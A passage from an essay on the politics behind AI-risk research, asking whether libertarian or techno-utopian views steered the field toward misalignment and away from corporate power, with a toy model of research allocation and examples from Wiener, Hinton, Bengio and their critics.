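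If people then choose their topics in proportion to what the field has found, about 16 will work on misalignment in the second year and four on companies. By the end of that year, the field will have found a total of 9.7 routes through misalignment and 4.7 through companies. The gap shrinks because fewer undiscovered routes through misalignment remain. Without the two people who started on companies, the field would have found no routes there in the first year, so nobody would have chosen that topic in the second year or any later year.

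A libertarian origin can't prove that a field made this mistake. If misalignment would kill everyone and corporate power would only make life worse, 18 to two might be a sensible division. But the origin removes a reason for trusting the division, and it suggests that the field should check companies first. The example applies more to people who learned the subject from Yudkowsky than to Yudkowsky, who considered corporate rule when Hibbard raised it and gave a reason for moving on.

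Libertarianism may not be the political origin that matters most here. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces a tradition of "up wing" thought, whose followers hope technology will move humanity beyond the conflict between left and right. Someone who expects that has little reason to study ownership, law or elections, whether or not they are libertarian. Yudkowsky's description of politics as a temporary means to a transhuman end fits this tradition better than it fits libertarianism. The tradition would also explain why socialists such as Hughes sometimes said as little about companies as the libertarians they criticized.

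### Reaching the same fear from the left

Several prominent people with other politics share the fear of misalignment, which we wouldn't expect if libertarian politics had produced it. The earliest is the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. He refused to help with missile research after the Second World War. He also worried about workers losing their power, and in 1949 he warned the head of the car workers' union that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment. In a 1960 article in *Science*, published before Bostrom and Yudkowsky were born, he argued that if we build a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want.

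Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, calls himself a socialist. *The New Yorker* reported in 2015 that when Bostrom asked him about the future of AI, Hinton said he expected political systems to use it to terrorize people. He then thought human-level AI was many decades away. In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely, and warned that AI might take control from humanity. He had come to think that digital minds might learn better than brains, because thousands of copies can instantly share what any one of them learns. His politics hadn't changed and he kept his old worry, as we would expect if technical considerations had led him to the new one.

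Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural networks, made a similar turn the same year, after ChatGPT came out. He has argued for publicly funded, democratically controlled laboratories that would prepare defenses against rogue AI. In 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that the race for profit is what makes an AI catastrophe likely.

These cases aren't equally independent. Hinton and Bengio had known of the arguments for years before they accepted them, and most left-wing writers of the 2020s probably met them through Bostrom, Yudkowsky or their readers. Wiener can't have met them that way. The belief can also be convenient for the left. A danger that private companies create is a good reason for public control, so solution attraction could work on socialists too. Hinton and Bengio had a different reason to find the belief unwelcome, since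 it meant that their life's work might do terrible harm.

### The critics' origins

Bloor thought a sociologist's explanations should also apply to sociology. By the same principle, critics who attribute the early thinkers' threat model to politics should consider how politics shaped their own. From Barbrook and Cameron on, most of these critics were on the left and distrusted large companies before they considered AI, and they concluded that large companies were the real danger. Several have also believed that AGI is mostly hype, which would mean they need not choose between the dangers of AGI and those of companies. According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres describe earlier attempts at AGI as largely unsuccessful, but general-purpose models have since made that judgment hard to rely on.

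*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the origins of the critics' own ideas. Gebru and Torres compare the belief in a coming AI utopia to religious prophecy, and the post traces this comparison to early and mid-twentieth-century arguments over whether Christians could build the kingdom of God on Earth. Even if that history is correct, it is no more evidence about whether Gebru and Torres are right than Julian Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society is evidence about superintelligence.

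Brennan does something similar at the end of the *Asterisk* essay, tracing Torres's criticism to a complete rejection of technological progress and noting Torres's call for an end to economic growth. Before that, Brennan answers many of Torres's arguments, which is the order Lewis asked for. But whether Torres's ideal society is appalling has no bearing on whether anyone can test a system with no defined purpose. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan asks how anyone would enforce it without the threat of force, which is what Torres condemned Yudkowsky for.

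Two groups with opposite blind spots can do much better together than either can alone. If a second field, made up of critics, joins the invented field of 20 researchers and puts 18 people on companies and two on misalignment, each danger will have 20 people working on it. Together, the two fields can expect to find 8.8 of the ten routes to each catastrophe. If each field dismisses the other's work because of who wrote it, its members will still know of 8.5 routes to one catastrophe and 1.9 to the other.
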